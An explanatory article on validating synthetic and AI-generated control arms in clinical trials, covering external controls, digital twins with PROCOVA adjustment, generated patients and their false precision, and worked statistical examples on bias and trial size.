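# Validating AI-Generated Control Arms and Simulated Clinical Trials

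## What are synthetic control arms and simulated trials?

A clinical trial usually compares patients who receive a new treatment with a control group that does not. A synthetic control arm replaces control patients randomised in the same trial with a comparison group that a model has selected, weighted, predicted or generated. A simulated trial runs entirely on a computer, using virtual patients and modelled treatment effects for both groups.

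The vocabulary is unsettled. IQVIA's *Digital “Twinning”* (2026), a brief from a large contract research company, distinguishes external comparators, synthetic controls, digital twins, synthetic twins and synthetic data. Economists use "synthetic control" for a different method, which compares one region that adopted a policy with a weighted average of regions or countries that did not.

### What a control group is for

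Each patient who enters a trial has two possible outcomes, Y¹ with the treatment and Y⁰ without it. The difference Y¹ − Y⁰ is the treatment's effect on that patient. Nobody can observe this difference, because each patient either takes the treatment or does not, so researchers estimate the average effect across a group instead.

Even the average effect is easy to get wrong. Hernán and Robins, in *Causal Inference* (2024), imagine 20 Greek gods and list whether each would die with and without a heart transplant. Ten would die with a transplant and ten would die without one, so the average effect is zero, although the operation would kill six gods and save six others. An investigator would see only one of the two outcomes for each god. Of the 13 gods who receive transplants, 7 die (54%), compared with 3 of the 7 who don't (43%). The transplant therefore looks harmful, which could happen if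 surgeons had operated on the sicker gods.

Randomisation removes that problem. A coin toss takes no account of how ill a patient is, or of anything else about the patient, measured or unmeasured. Hernán and Robins compare Y⁰ and Y¹ to a person's genes: they are fixed before the coin lands, so the coin cannot depend on them. The two groups are then exchangeable, meaning that they would have had the same outcomes on average if neither had received the treatment. (The textbook definition asks for the same equality if both had received it.) With A = 1 for the treated group and A = 0 for the controls, the condition is

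E[Y⁰ | A = 1] = E[Y⁰ | A = 0].

The left side is how the treated patients would have fared without treatment. Nobody can observe this, but anyone can calculate the right side, which is the control group's average result. Chance still leaves some imbalance between the groups in a small trial, but the standard statistical tests allow for it. A synthetic control arm is an attempt to estimate the left side with fewer control patients, or with none.

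ICH, the body through which drug regulators and industry agree common guidelines, considered this possibility in *Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2000). It reasoned that if doctors could reliably predict the course of a disease, a trial could compare treated patients with the known outcome of the untreated disease instead of with a control group. ICH judged that in most situations nobody could predict well enough. Much of the case for digital twins is the claim that, for some diseases, such predictions are now good enough.

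### The imaginary trial and its estimand

In an imaginary trial for a rare nerve disease, the sponsor (the company responsible for the trial) plans to randomise 100 patients to a new drug and 100 to placebo, and to score their physical function after 12 months.

Before choosing a method, the sponsor has to fix the estimand, the exact treatment effect the study aims to measure. FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), guidance from the US drug regulator, builds an estimand from the treatments compared, the population, the outcome variable and a summary such as a difference in means. The estimand must also specify how to handle "intercurrent events", such as a patient stopping the drug or starting another one. For the nerve disease, one estimand is the mean difference in 12-month score between drug and placebo, among adults diagnosed in the past two years, whether or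 not they kept taking their assigned treatment. A second estimand replaces the last clause with "if nobody had started another medicine", and its true value may be different. The choice affects which data the sponsor can borrow, since a registry with no record of when patients started other medicines can hardly support the second estimand.

### Why sponsors want alternatives

Rare diseases are the clearest reason to use an outside control group. If a few hundred people in a country have a condition, a sponsor may never recruit enough patients for both a treatment group and a control group. ICH accepted that giving every enrolled patient the test drug is particularly valuable in such cases, but added that a properly cautious estimate of the outside group's outcome can push the required number of patients back up.

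There is also reluctance to accept placebo. In the talk *AI Digital Twins and Synthetic Data*, Bertolini (2025), a scientist at Unlearn.AI, which sells digital twins, quoted the FDA official Janet Woodcock's question to people who want placebo-controlled trials: "would you be willing to die to give a p-value?" ICH called such reluctance understandable when an illness is serious and has no satisfactory treatment. But patients on placebo have often missed little benefit because, as ICH also pointed out, many promising therapies showed smaller effects than expected, or none, in controlled trials.

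Cost and time are concerns in trials for every disease. Phase 3 trials, the large ones that usually precede approval, often cost more than $100 million and take years, according to TechTarget's *How digital twins are reshaping clinical trials*. In McKinsey's *Lykke Hinsch Gylvin on the cutting edge of clinical trial design*, Gylvin, of the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim, says that several of the company's studies use digital twins and that the benefits are speed and fewer patients on placebo. Demand is also growing in China. In September 2026, Yicai Global's *Digital Twins Push Into Clinical Trials, but Data, Regulation Hold the Key* reported that the founder of one medical modelling company had received requests for virtual patients from four groups of clients within a month, including drugmakers and hospitals.

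### Five methods, from least to most replacement

**Digital twins that adjust a randomised comparison.** A digital twin is a model's prediction of how one trial participant would have fared without the treatment. It need not involve a three-dimensional model of the body or live data from wearable sensors. Developers train the model on records of past patients. Bertolini described Unlearn's Alzheimer's data as covering about 15,000 people from the control arms of 36 trials and 20,000 more from seven observational studies. Developers hold back part of such data, train many candidate models on the rest, and keep the one that best matches the held-back records. The chosen model then uses each participant's measurements on entering the trial to predict a range of possible outcomes.

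The trial still randomises. The analyst simply adds each participant's predicted score, m, to the regression that estimates the effect:

Y = β₀ + β₁A + β₂m + error.

Here β₁ is the effect of the drug. The prediction accounts for some of the variation between patients, so β₁ can be estimated more precisely. Unlearn calls its version PROCOVA, short for prognostic covariate adjustment. A sponsor can use the added precision to run the trial with a smaller placebo group. Bertolini's hypothetical Alzheimer's trial needs 1,433 participants instead of 1,600 to keep the same 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and all 167 fewer participants come from the placebo arm. Enrolment takes 19 months instead of 21, and the cost falls from $560 million to $501 million. These are a vendor's planning figures, and they assume that the twins remove about 12% of the variance. The same proportional cut in the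 nerve disease trial would leave 79 placebo patients, so the trial would lose the results of 21 people.

**Matched external controls.** Now suppose the sponsor enrols only 100 patients and gives all of them the drug. An external control is a comparison group of real patients from outside the trial, whose characteristics and outcomes come from a source such as a registry or an earlier trial. Typically, a model uses age, severity and similar measurements to estimate how likely each person was to belong to the trial rather than the registry. The analyst then picks or reweights the registry patients until the two groups are similar on those measurements. The resulting external control is also a synthetic control arm.

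The comparison still uses only real patients and their real outcomes. However, the sponsor no longer collects data on 100 placebo patients who would have been followed over the same months as the treated patients, with the same tests and by the same staff, who would not have known which patients were on the drug. Hybrid designs keep a small randomised control group and add outside patients to it.

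**Digital twins as the control group.** Huxiu's *“AI医生”卖不出去，“AI患者”却已经被标到了260多万* (2026), a Chinese article on the market for virtual patients, describes a trial almost identical to the nerve disease trial. A sponsor needs 200 patients with a rare disease but cannot find that many. It recruits 100, treats them all, and builds a twin of each from medical records, scans and medication history to serve as the control group. The inputs are the same as for adjustment, but the sponsor observes no untreated patients during the trial.

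The model's errors matter more when twins are the only control. Suppose treated patients lose 10 points in a year, placebo patients would have lost 11, and the model predicts a loss of 13. In a randomised trial, the model's two-point error applies to both groups and cancels, leaving an effect of about 1 point. With twins as the only control, the sponsor reports an effect of 13 − 10 = 3 points. Jon Walsh, Unlearn's co-founder, told TechTarget that adjustment is "much safer than synthetic controls". He sees a place for twins as controls in early trials, where a company is deciding whether to continue with a drug, and in trials where ethics require that every patient receive the drug.

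**Generated patients** are artificial records drawn from a model trained on real ones. The model estimates how all the variables vary together, from starting measurements to outcomes, and then produces complete new records that don't belong to any real person. Bertolini distinguishes generated patients from digital twins, which start from an actual participant's data. A developer can generate 100 or 10,000 patients who meet the trial's entry criteria, but the extra records add no information about the disease beyond what the real ones contain. Bertolini lists simulating future trials, enlarging training sets and anonymising sensitive data as applications. Using generated patients as the control arm is more ambitious, because the sponsor collects no starting measurements or outcomes from control patients and has no medical charts to check when a value looks odd.

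The records can also be images. Healthcare in Europe's *Building trust in AI-generated health data* (2026) describes a statistical tool for judging whether generated images are accurate enough for trials of imaging devices. A collaboration led by Virginia Tech developed the tool, hoping to bring such devices to market in months instead of years.

In a **fully simulated trial**, the model supplies Y¹ as well as Y⁰. The inputs are past patient data and whatever the developer knows about the treatment, such as its chemistry, laboratory results, earlier human doses, or the shape and stiffness of an implant. The computer creates virtual patients and calculates their outcomes with and without the treatment. Nobody takes the nerve drug, so the sponsor collects no new human outcomes.

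The company adsilico, a University of Leeds spinout, works close to this end of the range. Its platform uses generative AI to build synthetic hearts and blood vessels from anonymised scans, then simulates the physics of an implant inside each one, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The FDA Made Simulation Admissible. The Hard Part Is Whose Simulation Counts* (2026). A simulated trial differs from an emulated trial, which analyses real patient records in a way designed to copy the protocol of a randomised trial.

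### Mechanistic models, learned models and AI modellers

The adsilico platform combines mechanistic and machine-learning models. A mechanistic model consists of equations for how a body or device works, such as how fast the liver clears a drug or how blood flows past a valve. Developers take the equations from physiology or physics and use data to set some of the quantities in them. A machine-learning model is a flexible formula with many adjustable numbers, which training sets so that the output matches past records. Unlearn's twins are machine-learning models. Bertolini argued that mechanistic models limit flexibility, require risky assumptions and most likely fit the true process poorly.

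That argument is stronger for control groups than for treatments. Records of untreated patients contain no information about the effect of a new drug, so a model trained on them can predict Y⁰ but cannot by itself predict Y¹. A simulated trial of the drug has to take the effect from equations for the drug's action, data on similar drugs, or an assumption. FDA's *M15 General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development* (2026) covers both mechanistic and machine learning models, alone or in combination. It identifies gaps in knowledge as the characteristic weakness of mechanistic models and overfitting as that of machine learning. An overfitted model closely matches quirks of the training records that will not recur in new patients. FDA's guidance for devices is narrower. *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) covers physics-based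 and mechanistic models and expressly excludes machine learning.

In all of these cases, any AI involved is the model that produces the predicted score or the synthetic heart. AI can also be the modeller, choosing the registry records, defining the outcome, writing and running the code, and drafting the report. The resulting analysis may be an ordinary regression with no machine learning in it. Drug companies already license AI agents for research. According to pharmaphorum's *Boehringer signs AI drug discovery deal with Owkin*, AstraZeneca took a three-year licence to one such system, Owkin's K Pro, and plans to build its own agents on it. Such agents could plausibly assemble a control arm from patient records. The typical danger is a specification error, which is a mistake in what the analysis is set to compute. Code with this kind of error can still run without any warning.

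### Context of use, verification and validation

Whether a model is good enough depends on its context of use, which is the specific question it helps to answer and its role in answering it. Regulators' frameworks start from a description of this context. One example is "predicted 12-month scores, entered as a covariate in a randomised trial of 179 patients". Another is "predicted 12-month scores as the only comparison for 100 treated patients". "A model of nerve disease progression" is not a context of use because it leaves out how the model will be used.

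Verification is checking that the model and code match their specification. The FDA's account of verification covers the code, the equations and the accuracy of the calculations. A program that reads months as weeks, for example, fails verification. Validation is checking that the model's outputs match reality closely enough for the context of use, ideally against data that were not used to build the model.

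A twin model that passes verification can still fail validation. Its code may be correct, but if its training records predate a better standard treatment, it will predict too steep a decline for patients who enrol today. Whether the model passes validation can also depend on the context of use. A two-point error that does little harm in the randomised trial of 179 would triple the drug's apparent effect in the trial with no placebo group.

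## Why can a modelled control group mislead?

The two-point error that tripled the nerve drug's apparent effect is one case of an identity that holds for every control group from outside the trial. Let C be the average outcome in the outside group, whether it consists of registry patients, digital twins or generated records. Take the treated patients' average minus C, then subtract and add back the average that those same patients would have had without the drug:

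E[Y¹ | A = 1] − C = (E[Y¹ | A = 1] − E[Y⁰ | A = 1]) + (E[Y⁰ | A = 1] − C).

The observed difference in outcomes equals the treatment effect plus the gap between how the trial's patients would have fared untreated and how the outside controls fared. Randomisation makes this gap zero on average. In other designs, it can be any size, positive or negative, and the sponsor cannot calculate it because nobody observes the trial's patients untreated.

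Suppose the sponsor gives the nerve drug to 100 patients and counts as a responder anyone whose function score is no lower after 12 months. Of these patients, 30% respond, but 28% would have responded without the drug, so the drug adds 2 percentage points. If the sponsor instead compares them with patients in a registry, of whom 20% respond, the drug seems to add 10 points. The extra 8 points come from differences between the trial and the registry.

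Recruiting more patients does not help. With 1,000 treated patients and 1,000 registry patients, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 6 to 14 points and excludes the true effect. Confidence intervals and p-values account for chance, which did not cause this gap. At a November 2025 European Medicines Agency (EMA) workshop, several participants questioned whether p-values remain meaningful in comparisons with external controls.

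An 8-point gap would matter much less if the apparent gain were 60 points. The consultancy overview *Virtual Control Arms in Clinical Trials* (IntuitionLabs, 2026) notes that FDA's 2023 draft guidance warned against external controls when the expected effect is modest.

### Where the gap comes from

EMA's *Concept Paper on the Development of a Reflection Paper* (2026) lists exchangeable patients and compatible measurements among the principles for using outside data. Patients are not exchangeable if they differ in prognosis or care, and differences in measurement or follow-up distort the comparison even when the patients are identical.

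Prognosis is how a patient would probably fare without the drug. Suppose that people whose nerve disease has progressed slowly have a 32% chance of holding steady for a year, and people with fast disease have a 12% chance. The trial enrols 80% slow decliners, because many fast decliners are too ill to travel to the clinic. The registry takes everyone, and only 40% of its patients are slow decliners. Without the drug, 0.8 × 32 + 0.2 × 12 = 28% of trial patients would hold steady, compared with 0.4 × 32 + 0.6 × 12 = 20% of registry patients. The difference in patient mix accounts for the whole gap. This can happen even if no written entry rule mentions speed of decline. Two speakers at the EMA workshop urged sponsors to look for implicit problems with eligibility as well as explicit ones.

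Care also changes over time. If the registry's patients fell ill ten years ago and clinics now start breathing support earlier, the same kind of patient might have had a 20% chance then and a 28% chance now. More sensitive tests also find the disease sooner, so patients today are diagnosed at a milder stage than patients were a decade ago.

Measurement differs most for outcomes that depend on when and how doctors assess patients. Cancer trials judge tumour growth by standard criteria, while doctors in routine practice usually use looser ones. The timing of scans also matters. If a tumour starts to grow in week 5, a trial that scans every six weeks records progression in week 6, but a hospital that scans every twelve weeks records it in week 12. The outside controls then appear to go six weeks longer without progression than they would have on the trial's schedule, which hides some of the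 drug's benefit. Benjamin Ackerman of Johnson & Johnson argued at the workshop that statistical methods can align routine endpoints adequately with trial standards. These methods require evidence of how the two kinds of measurement relate, ideally from patients assessed both ways.

Dropout can create the same 8-point gap between identical groups. Suppose 28 of 100 registry patients hold steady and count as responders. If ten of those 28 feel well enough to skip the 12-month visit, the registry shows 18 responders out of 90, or 20%. If ten of the patients who declined miss the visit instead, it shows 28 out of 90, or 31%, and a drug that helped slightly could look useless.

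The timing of visits can also carry information, since some patients see a doctor mainly when they feel worse. *Psych-ECA* (2026), a benchmark for synthetic control arms in psychiatry, varied how strongly visit times depended on the patients' condition. Conventional model-based controls produced too many false positives, and carrying each patient's last score forward did far worse. Scribe, a method that attaches calibrated error bands to its predictions, kept false positives at or below the intended rate and could still detect real effects.

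An analyst can also create a gap between the groups, for instance by choosing a different time zero for each. Sponsors and regulators have disagreed about whether external controls were adequate in real applications, including one for Huntington's disease.

### Matching and weighting

Statisticians can remove the part of the gap that comes from recorded differences. Matched external controls rely on each person's probability of belonging to the trial, which statisticians call the propensity score. For a person with characteristics x, it is

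e(x) = P(A = 1 | X = x).

The analyst usually estimates the propensity score, e, which is the probability that a patient with given recorded characteristics is in the trial, by fitting a logistic regression to the pooled records. In matching, the analyst pairs each trial patient with a registry patient whose score is close and leaves out the rest of the registry. In weighting, the analyst keeps every registry patient but gives each a weight of e/(1 − e), so those who resemble the trial's patients count for more. The analyst then checks that the two groups have similar averages on each recorded characteristic before comparing outcomes.

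Suppose the registry holds 1,000 patients and does record how fast each one declined in the past. Weighting works like this:

| | Trial patients | Registry patients | Propensity score | Weight | Registry patients after weighting | Responders after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow decliners | 80 | 400 | 80/480 | 0.2 | 80 | 25.6 |
| Fast decliners | 20 | 600 | 20/620 | 0.033 | 20 | 2.4 |
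| Total | 100 | 1,000 | | | 100 | 28 |

The weighted registry has the same mix as the trial and a response rate of 28%, so the sponsor reports the correct effect of 2 points. Matching gives the same result, on average, by picking 80 slow and 20 fast decliners. Neither method could correct the mix if the registry contained no slow decliners.

Suppose instead that the registry doesn't record speed of decline, and that the two groups are alike in everything it does record, such as age and sex. All 1,100 people then have the same score, 100/1,100, and every registry patient gets a weight of 0.1. After weighting, the registry group still has 40% slow decliners and a 20% response rate, and the sponsor reports a difference of 10 points. The balance check looks perfect because it covers only what the registry records.

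Recorded information can help if it is related to what is missing. If the registry notes who uses a wheelchair, weighting on wheelchair use will correct for some of the difference in speed of decline. A flexible machine-learning model may use such information better than a simple regression does. But *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development*, a 2026 review, goes further and suggests that generative models "may account for hidden confounding variables", meaning unrecorded causes of both group membership and outcome.

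A modelled control group can mislead because the records it is built from may not show whether better results came from the drug or from differences between the patients. Suppose 30% of treated patients in a trial respond, compared with 20% of patients in a registry, and the two groups match on age and sex. If the groups are alike in every other way, the drug adds 10 points. If the trial has more patients whose disease progresses slowly, the drug might add only 2. A method that uses only these records must give the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in at least one of them. Telling the cases apart requires outside knowledge, such as a study of how fast trial volunteers typically decline. According to IntuitionLabs, FDA's draft guidance expresses doubt that sponsors often have enough of this knowledge, because doctors poorly understand the natural course of many diseases and data on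 suspected confounders may be missing.

### Ten thousand patients from one hundred

All of this applies to generated patients too. A generator that imitates the registry perfectly also reproduces its 20% response rate. Generated patients also create false precision, even when the real controls come from the right population.

Suppose 100 such controls have scores with a standard deviation of 10. The standard error of their average is 10/√100 = 1, so the average typically lies about a point from the true population value. A generator trained on these controls reproduces their mean and spread exactly, and the sponsor uses it to make 10,000 records. A standard formula then gives a standard error of 10/√10,000 = 0.1 and a 95% interval of about ±0.2 points. But if the real patients happened to average a point too high, the generated patients will too. The error in the generated average therefore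 has a standard deviation of √(1² + 0.1²) = 1.005, about ten times what the formula gives, and the ±0.2 interval contains the true value only about 15% of the time.

The problem is less severe in a comparison with 100 treated patients, because the formula still accounts correctly for chance in the treated group. But a useless drug would still appear to have an effect in about 16% of trials, instead of the intended 5%.

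The extra records add no information unless the generator draws on further sources, such as earlier trials. *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* (Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) describes the same limit for training data. Records generated from further sources add information from those sources, but they also carry over any differences between those sources' patients and the trial's.

With n real and m generated records, multiplying the naive standard error by √(1 + m/n) corrects it. In the example, with 100 real patients and 10,000 generated records, the corrected standard error is 0.1 × √101 ≈ 1.005, slightly more than the standard error from the real patients alone.

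### False positives in experiments

That correction assumes that the generator's errors shrink with sample size as ordinary sampling errors do. In *The Real Deal Behind the Artificial Appeal*, Decruyenaere, Dehaene and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption on simulated patients with five variables: age, disease stage, a biomarker, therapy and death. They drew 200 datasets at each of five sizes from 50 to 5,000, trained a range of generators on them, and generated as many records as each dataset held. They tested whether the average age in the generated records differed from its true value. Without the correction, the false-positive rate exceeded 5%. The correction brought it back to about 5% for conventional statistical generators, but not for deep-learning ones.

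More data made the problem worse for CTGAN, a widely used deep-learning generator that trains one neural network to make records and another to tell them from real ones. Its naive standard error for average age was 46% too small with 50 patients and 79% too small with 5,000. Developers tune such generators to match the data overall, which leaves an error in any particular average. As the number of patients grows, that error shrinks more slowly than the standard formula assumes.

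The same team also treated 45,222 people in census data as the whole population and drew samples of 5,000 from them. The table gives the percentage of nominal 95% intervals that contained the true value.

| | Real data | Synthpop, naive | Synthpop, corrected | CTGAN, naive | CTGAN, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average age | 95.5 | 83.5 | 95 | 12 | 13 |
| Effect of age on income | 98 | 70.5 | 87 | 59 | 77 |

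Synthpop is mainly a conventional statistical generator. CTGAN's 12% is close to the 15% in the worked example but has a different cause. The generated datasets here were no larger than the real ones, so the number of records alone would have reduced coverage only about as much as it did for Synthpop.

These experiments concern single averages and associations. Sponsors are more likely to use generated patients to complete a control group that recruited too slowly. El Kababji, Mitsakakis and colleagues (2025) argue for this use in *Augmenting Insufficiently Accruing Oncology Clinical Trials Using Generative Models*. Published analyses of cancer trials replicated well when generated patients replaced some of the real ones, although most of those analyses involved few variables. The team also finds it appealing to plan smaller trials from the start, because the number of participants affects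 a trial's cost more than any other factor.

In *Evaluating virtual-control-augmented trials for reproducing treatment effects from original RCTs*, Fernandes, Porcher and colleagues (2025) got much worse results. They took two large stroke trials, simulated an early stop to control recruitment, and filled the remaining places with patients generated by CTGAN or a second generator, TVAE. In the larger trial, which enrolled 19,435 people, treatment had reduced death or dependency at 14 days by 1.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.4. When CTGAN completed the control group from its first 10% of patients, the estimate was an increase of 0.4 points, and from the first 50% it was a reduction of 2.1 points. The standard error stayed at 1.4 in both cases, as if every control were a real patient.

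The team then repeated the exercise with 1,000 random subsets of the controls. Neither original trial had found a significant effect, but in some settings up to 64% of the completed trials did, and up to 22% had confidence intervals that did not overlap the original. Fernandes and colleagues point out that they studied only two trials, and that trials of this kind are just large enough for their purpose, so a small shift can turn a null result into a significant one. Patients who join a trial late often differ from those who join early, but that cannot explain these errors, because the subsets were chosen at random.

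The two teams disagree about how well augmentation worked in their tests. A sponsor whose trial has actually failed to recruit enough patients cannot check how well it worked, because there is no complete trial to compare with. Kulynych and colleagues say the results of such a trial are in "epistemic limbo" because they may be better or worse than those from the real patients' data alone, and nobody can tell which.

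### Proposed corrections

Statisticians have proposed several corrections. In *Debiasing Synthetic Data Generated by Deep Generative Models*, Decruyenaere, Dehaene and colleagues (2024) adjust the generated records for a particular analysis. For an average, they generate a very large sample and shift every record by the difference between that sample's mean and the real patients' mean. They then multiply the standard error by √(1 + m/n), where m is the number of generated records and n is the number of real patients. For a regression coefficient, the shift depends on each record's other values.

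They tried this on the larger stroke trial, treating its 19,285 complete records as the population and drawing samples of 500. Of the first 15 intervals for the difference in deaths, 7 missed the true value before the adjustment and none missed it afterwards. In separate simulations, CTGAN's intervals for a regression coefficient still contained the true value less than 95% of the time. Whoever generates the data must also know the planned analysis and still have the real records. Even with unlimited generated records, the method can at best match an analysis of the real ones. The method therefore suits a hospital that wants to share data without releasing patients' files, but it can't make up for a sponsor's shortage of controls.

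Another approach relies mainly on real outcomes and uses a model only to assist. *Harnessing Synthetic Data from Generative AI for Statistical Inference* (Abdel-Azim, Wang and Lin, 2026) contrasts this with pooling real and generated records as if they were the same. One example is prediction-powered inference. Suppose a model predicts an average score of 62 for 10,000 real people whose outcomes have not been measured. For another 100 people with measured outcomes, the true scores average 3 points below the predictions, so the corrected estimate is 62 − 3 = 59. If the scores have a standard deviation of 10 and the prediction errors have a standard deviation of 5, the standard error falls from 1, using the 100 measured outcomes alone, to about 0.5.

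The gain in precision comes from the 10,000 people, who are real and whose characteristics carry information. As long as the 100 are a random subset of the whole group, the estimate stays valid even if the model is poor, although bad predictions can make it less precise than an estimate from the 100 outcomes alone. When every patient in a trial receives the drug, none has an untreated outcome, so the sponsor cannot calculate the 3-point correction for that population.

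Byun, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Inference with Imperfect Synthetic Data*, extend the idea to wholly generated records. Their intervals kept valid coverage in all the tasks they tried, and mean squared error fell by more than half in some tasks where real outcomes were scarce. The generators were language models, which can add outside information from their training data. Estimates from the generated data alone were badly biased.

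*Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) instead estimates a generator's error from its record on similar past tasks. Its experiments covered opinion research and AI evaluation. To apply this method to a control arm, a sponsor would need a series of past trials with both real and generated controls, and good reason to think the new trial resembles them.

### Lost subgroups and copied records

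Averages can also hide what happens to unusual patients. If 2% of people with the nerve disease carry a mutation that speeds it up, there is a 13% chance that 100 real controls include no carriers. A generator trained on a group without carriers has no data on them, however many records it produces. If the group includes two carriers, the generator may produce 200 carrier records from those two people's data.

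Generators can fail to reproduce some kinds of patients even when the training data include them. Abdel-Azim and colleagues describe "mode collapse", a known weakness of networks like CTGAN, in which the output covers only part of the variety in the data. The loss of rare cases gets worse each time a new generator is trained on the output of an old one. *Can Synthetic Data Allow for Smaller Sample Sizes in Chronic Urticaria Research?*, a 2025 study of patients with long-lasting hives, found no significant differences between generated and real data, either overall or in the subgroups it examined. However, the generated data were less accurate for categories with few real patients, and the study warned that generators often represent populations as more uniform than they are. A generated control arm could therefore lack the patients who decline fastest or have a rare side effect.

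A generator can also fail in the opposite way, by overfitting and reproducing its training patients almost exactly, which defeats one of the main purposes of generating data. In *Synthetic data as external control arms in scarce single-arm clinical trials*, Elvatun, Knoors and colleagues (2025) explored using generated records in place of registry data because access to the originals is slow and patients in small groups are easy to re-identify.

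Generated records are not automatically anonymous. Chassat, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Valid Generative Clinical Trial Data with Survival Endpoints*, scored their generated controls on a measure based on how many people share the same identifying details. The scores were about 4 to 6, but EMA's policy recommends more than 11 for public release. Adding a moderate amount of random noise during training barely helped. Kulynych and colleagues explain that anyone who can get accurate answers to enough simple questions about a dataset can reconstruct most of the individual records. Data that are faithful for every possible analysis therefore cannot also be private.

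### Why resemblance is not enough

Developers usually judge generated patients by how closely they resemble real ones. A program that copied each of the 100 controls a hundred times would get a perfect score for resemblance and would also produce the naive standard error of 0.1.

Similarity scores can miss the relationships that a trial depends on. In simulations by Decruyenaere and colleagues, therapy had an effect on death, but the effect was absent from the records CTGAN generated, even when it was trained on 5,000 patients. The team had tuned CTGAN on a score that compares one variable at a time and averages the results. Such a score can be high when ages, therapies and deaths each occur in the right proportions, even if the deaths are assigned to patients with the wrong ages and therapies.

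Chassat and colleagues tested whether closer resemblance to real controls leads to valid results. They built a generator for survival data, where the outcome is the time until an event such as death, and compared it with two existing ones on simulated data and four phase 3 trials. Theirs resembled the real controls more closely, particularly in survival. But in the simulations, all three generators gave too many false positives when the treatment had no effect.

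To address this, the team generated 200 control groups each time and kept the one whose survival curve best matched the real controls, which helped considerably. In some settings, a generator trained on 100 controls gave about as much power to detect an effect as 300 real controls would, and the team regarded this as genuine augmentation. But false positives remained somewhat too common, and became more so as the generated group grew relative to the real one. A test that produces too many false positives also detects more real effects, so the extra power is weak evidence of extra information. The gain shrank or disappeared when the time patients left the study depended on their characteristics, as it often does in practice.

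In a fully simulated trial, one model generates the patients and another generates their outcomes, and *Digital Twins for Clinical Development* (2026) warns that the errors compound. Suppose the nerve drug helps only fast decliners, raising their response by 10 points. They make up 20% of the real trial, so the average effect is 2 points. If the first model generates 60% fast decliners, as in the registry, and the second predicts a 15-point benefit for them, the simulated average effect is 9 points.

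## Can predictions shrink a randomised control group?

The most cautious use of digital twins keeps randomisation and only adjusts the comparison for the predictions. In a large trial, a bad model can then make the result less precise than planned, but it cannot create a false difference between the groups.

### How PROCOVA works

The best-documented version is Unlearn's PROCOVA. Schuler, Walsh and colleagues (2020) described and tested it in *Increasing the efficiency of randomized trial estimates via linear adjustment*. The method has three steps.

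1. A developer trains a model on past patients who received placebo or standard care. Its prediction for a new participant is called the prognostic score. Unlearn uses neural networks and takes the average of the outcomes they forecast, but simpler models also work. Schuler and colleagues used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and trained it on 6,919 people with early Alzheimer's disease.

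2. The sponsor estimates how strongly the scores correlate with real outcomes, using records that the developer did not train on, and sets the size of the trial accordingly.

3. When the trial ends, the analyst takes the scores of all participants, treated and untreated, and fits the regression

Y = β₀ + β₁A + β₂m + error.

As before, m is the score and β₁ is the drug's effect. Statisticians call this regression an analysis of covariance (ANCOVA) and have long used it to adjust for age or initial severity. Some heart disease trials already adjust for the Framingham risk score, which is itself a prediction based on data from earlier patients.

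### Why a bad prediction does not bias the comparison

The regression's estimate of the drug effect equals

(Ȳ₁ − Ȳ₀) − β₂(m̄₁ − m̄₀),

where the bars are averages and the subscripts 1 and 0 mark the drug and placebo groups. The first bracket is the plain difference in outcomes. The second is the difference in predictions. Suppose the drug group ends the year 2 points ahead, but its patients had predictions 0.5 points better to begin with, and β₂ is 0.8. The regression subtracts 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 points for this head start and reports an effect of 1.6.

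Randomisation makes m̄₁ − m̄₀ zero on average for any model, so the nerve disease model's two-point error cancelled in the randomised trial. If the scores are pure noise, the estimated β₂ is close to zero and the scores barely affect the regression.

This argument requires that the scores use only information from before treatment and that the developer fixed the model without using the trial's outcomes. If an analyst updated the predictions with each patient's six-month results, the predictions would reflect the drug's effect, and the regression would subtract part of that effect.

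Schuler and colleagues checked the argument in simulations. They trained a model on 10,000 simulated past patients, applied it to a trial of 500, and repeated this 10,000 times. Adjusting for ordinary starting measurements gave an average squared error of 0.051, and adding the score cut it to 0.017. When they trained the model on a population unlike the trial's, the error was 0.050 without the score and 0.049 with it, so the score made almost no difference.

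### How much precision a prediction buys

Let σ² be the variance of outcomes within each group, σₘ the standard deviation of the scores, and ρ the correlation between score and outcome. Subtracting β₂m from each outcome leaves a variance of

σ² − 2β₂ρσσₘ + β₂²σₘ².

This is smallest when β₂ = ρσ/σₘ, which is roughly the slope that the regression finds, and the minimum is σ²(1 − ρ²). With n₁ treated patients and n₀ controls, the variance of the estimated effect is therefore about

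σ²(1 − ρ²)(1/n₁ + 1/n₀).

A trial with 200 patients in each group and no predictions has a variance of σ²(1/200 + 1/200) = 0.01σ². With a correlation of 0.5, 1 − ρ² is 0.75. To get the same precision with 200 treated patients, the sponsor needs

0.75 × (1/200 + 1/n₀) = 0.01,

which gives n₀ = 120.

Removing 80 patients shrinks the control group by 40% but the whole trial by only 20%. Cutting both groups to 150 would give the same precision with 300 participants instead of 320. A company can therefore describe the same score as saving 25% of participants across both groups or 40% of controls. In general, the two figures are ρ² and 2ρ²/(1 + ρ²).

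A correlation of 0.5 is on the high side. According to Schuler and colleagues, biostatisticians' folk wisdom is that a good model explains 10–30% of the variance in outcomes, which means a correlation of about 0.32 to 0.55.

If the sponsor enrols 120 controls and the correlation turns out to be lower than planned, the trial is too small. Suppose the plan gave an 80% chance of detecting the drug's effect. That chance falls to about 72% if the correlation is 0.3, and to 68% if the score is useless. A poor model therefore makes the trial more likely to miss a drug that works, but a useless drug still passes the test only 5% of the time.

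### What the smaller trial assumes

The formula assumes that the score predicts outcomes equally well in both groups. But the developer trained it on untreated patients, and an effective drug may change which patients do well. *Prediction-powered Inference for Clinical Trials* gives an Alzheimer's example in which the correlation was 0.625 among controls and only 0.125 among treated patients. With equal groups and equal variances, the relevant correlation is the average of the two, here 0.375. Its square gives the expected share of variance explained, 14%. In practice, the model explained about 15%. A sponsor who had planned from the controls alone would have expected 39%.

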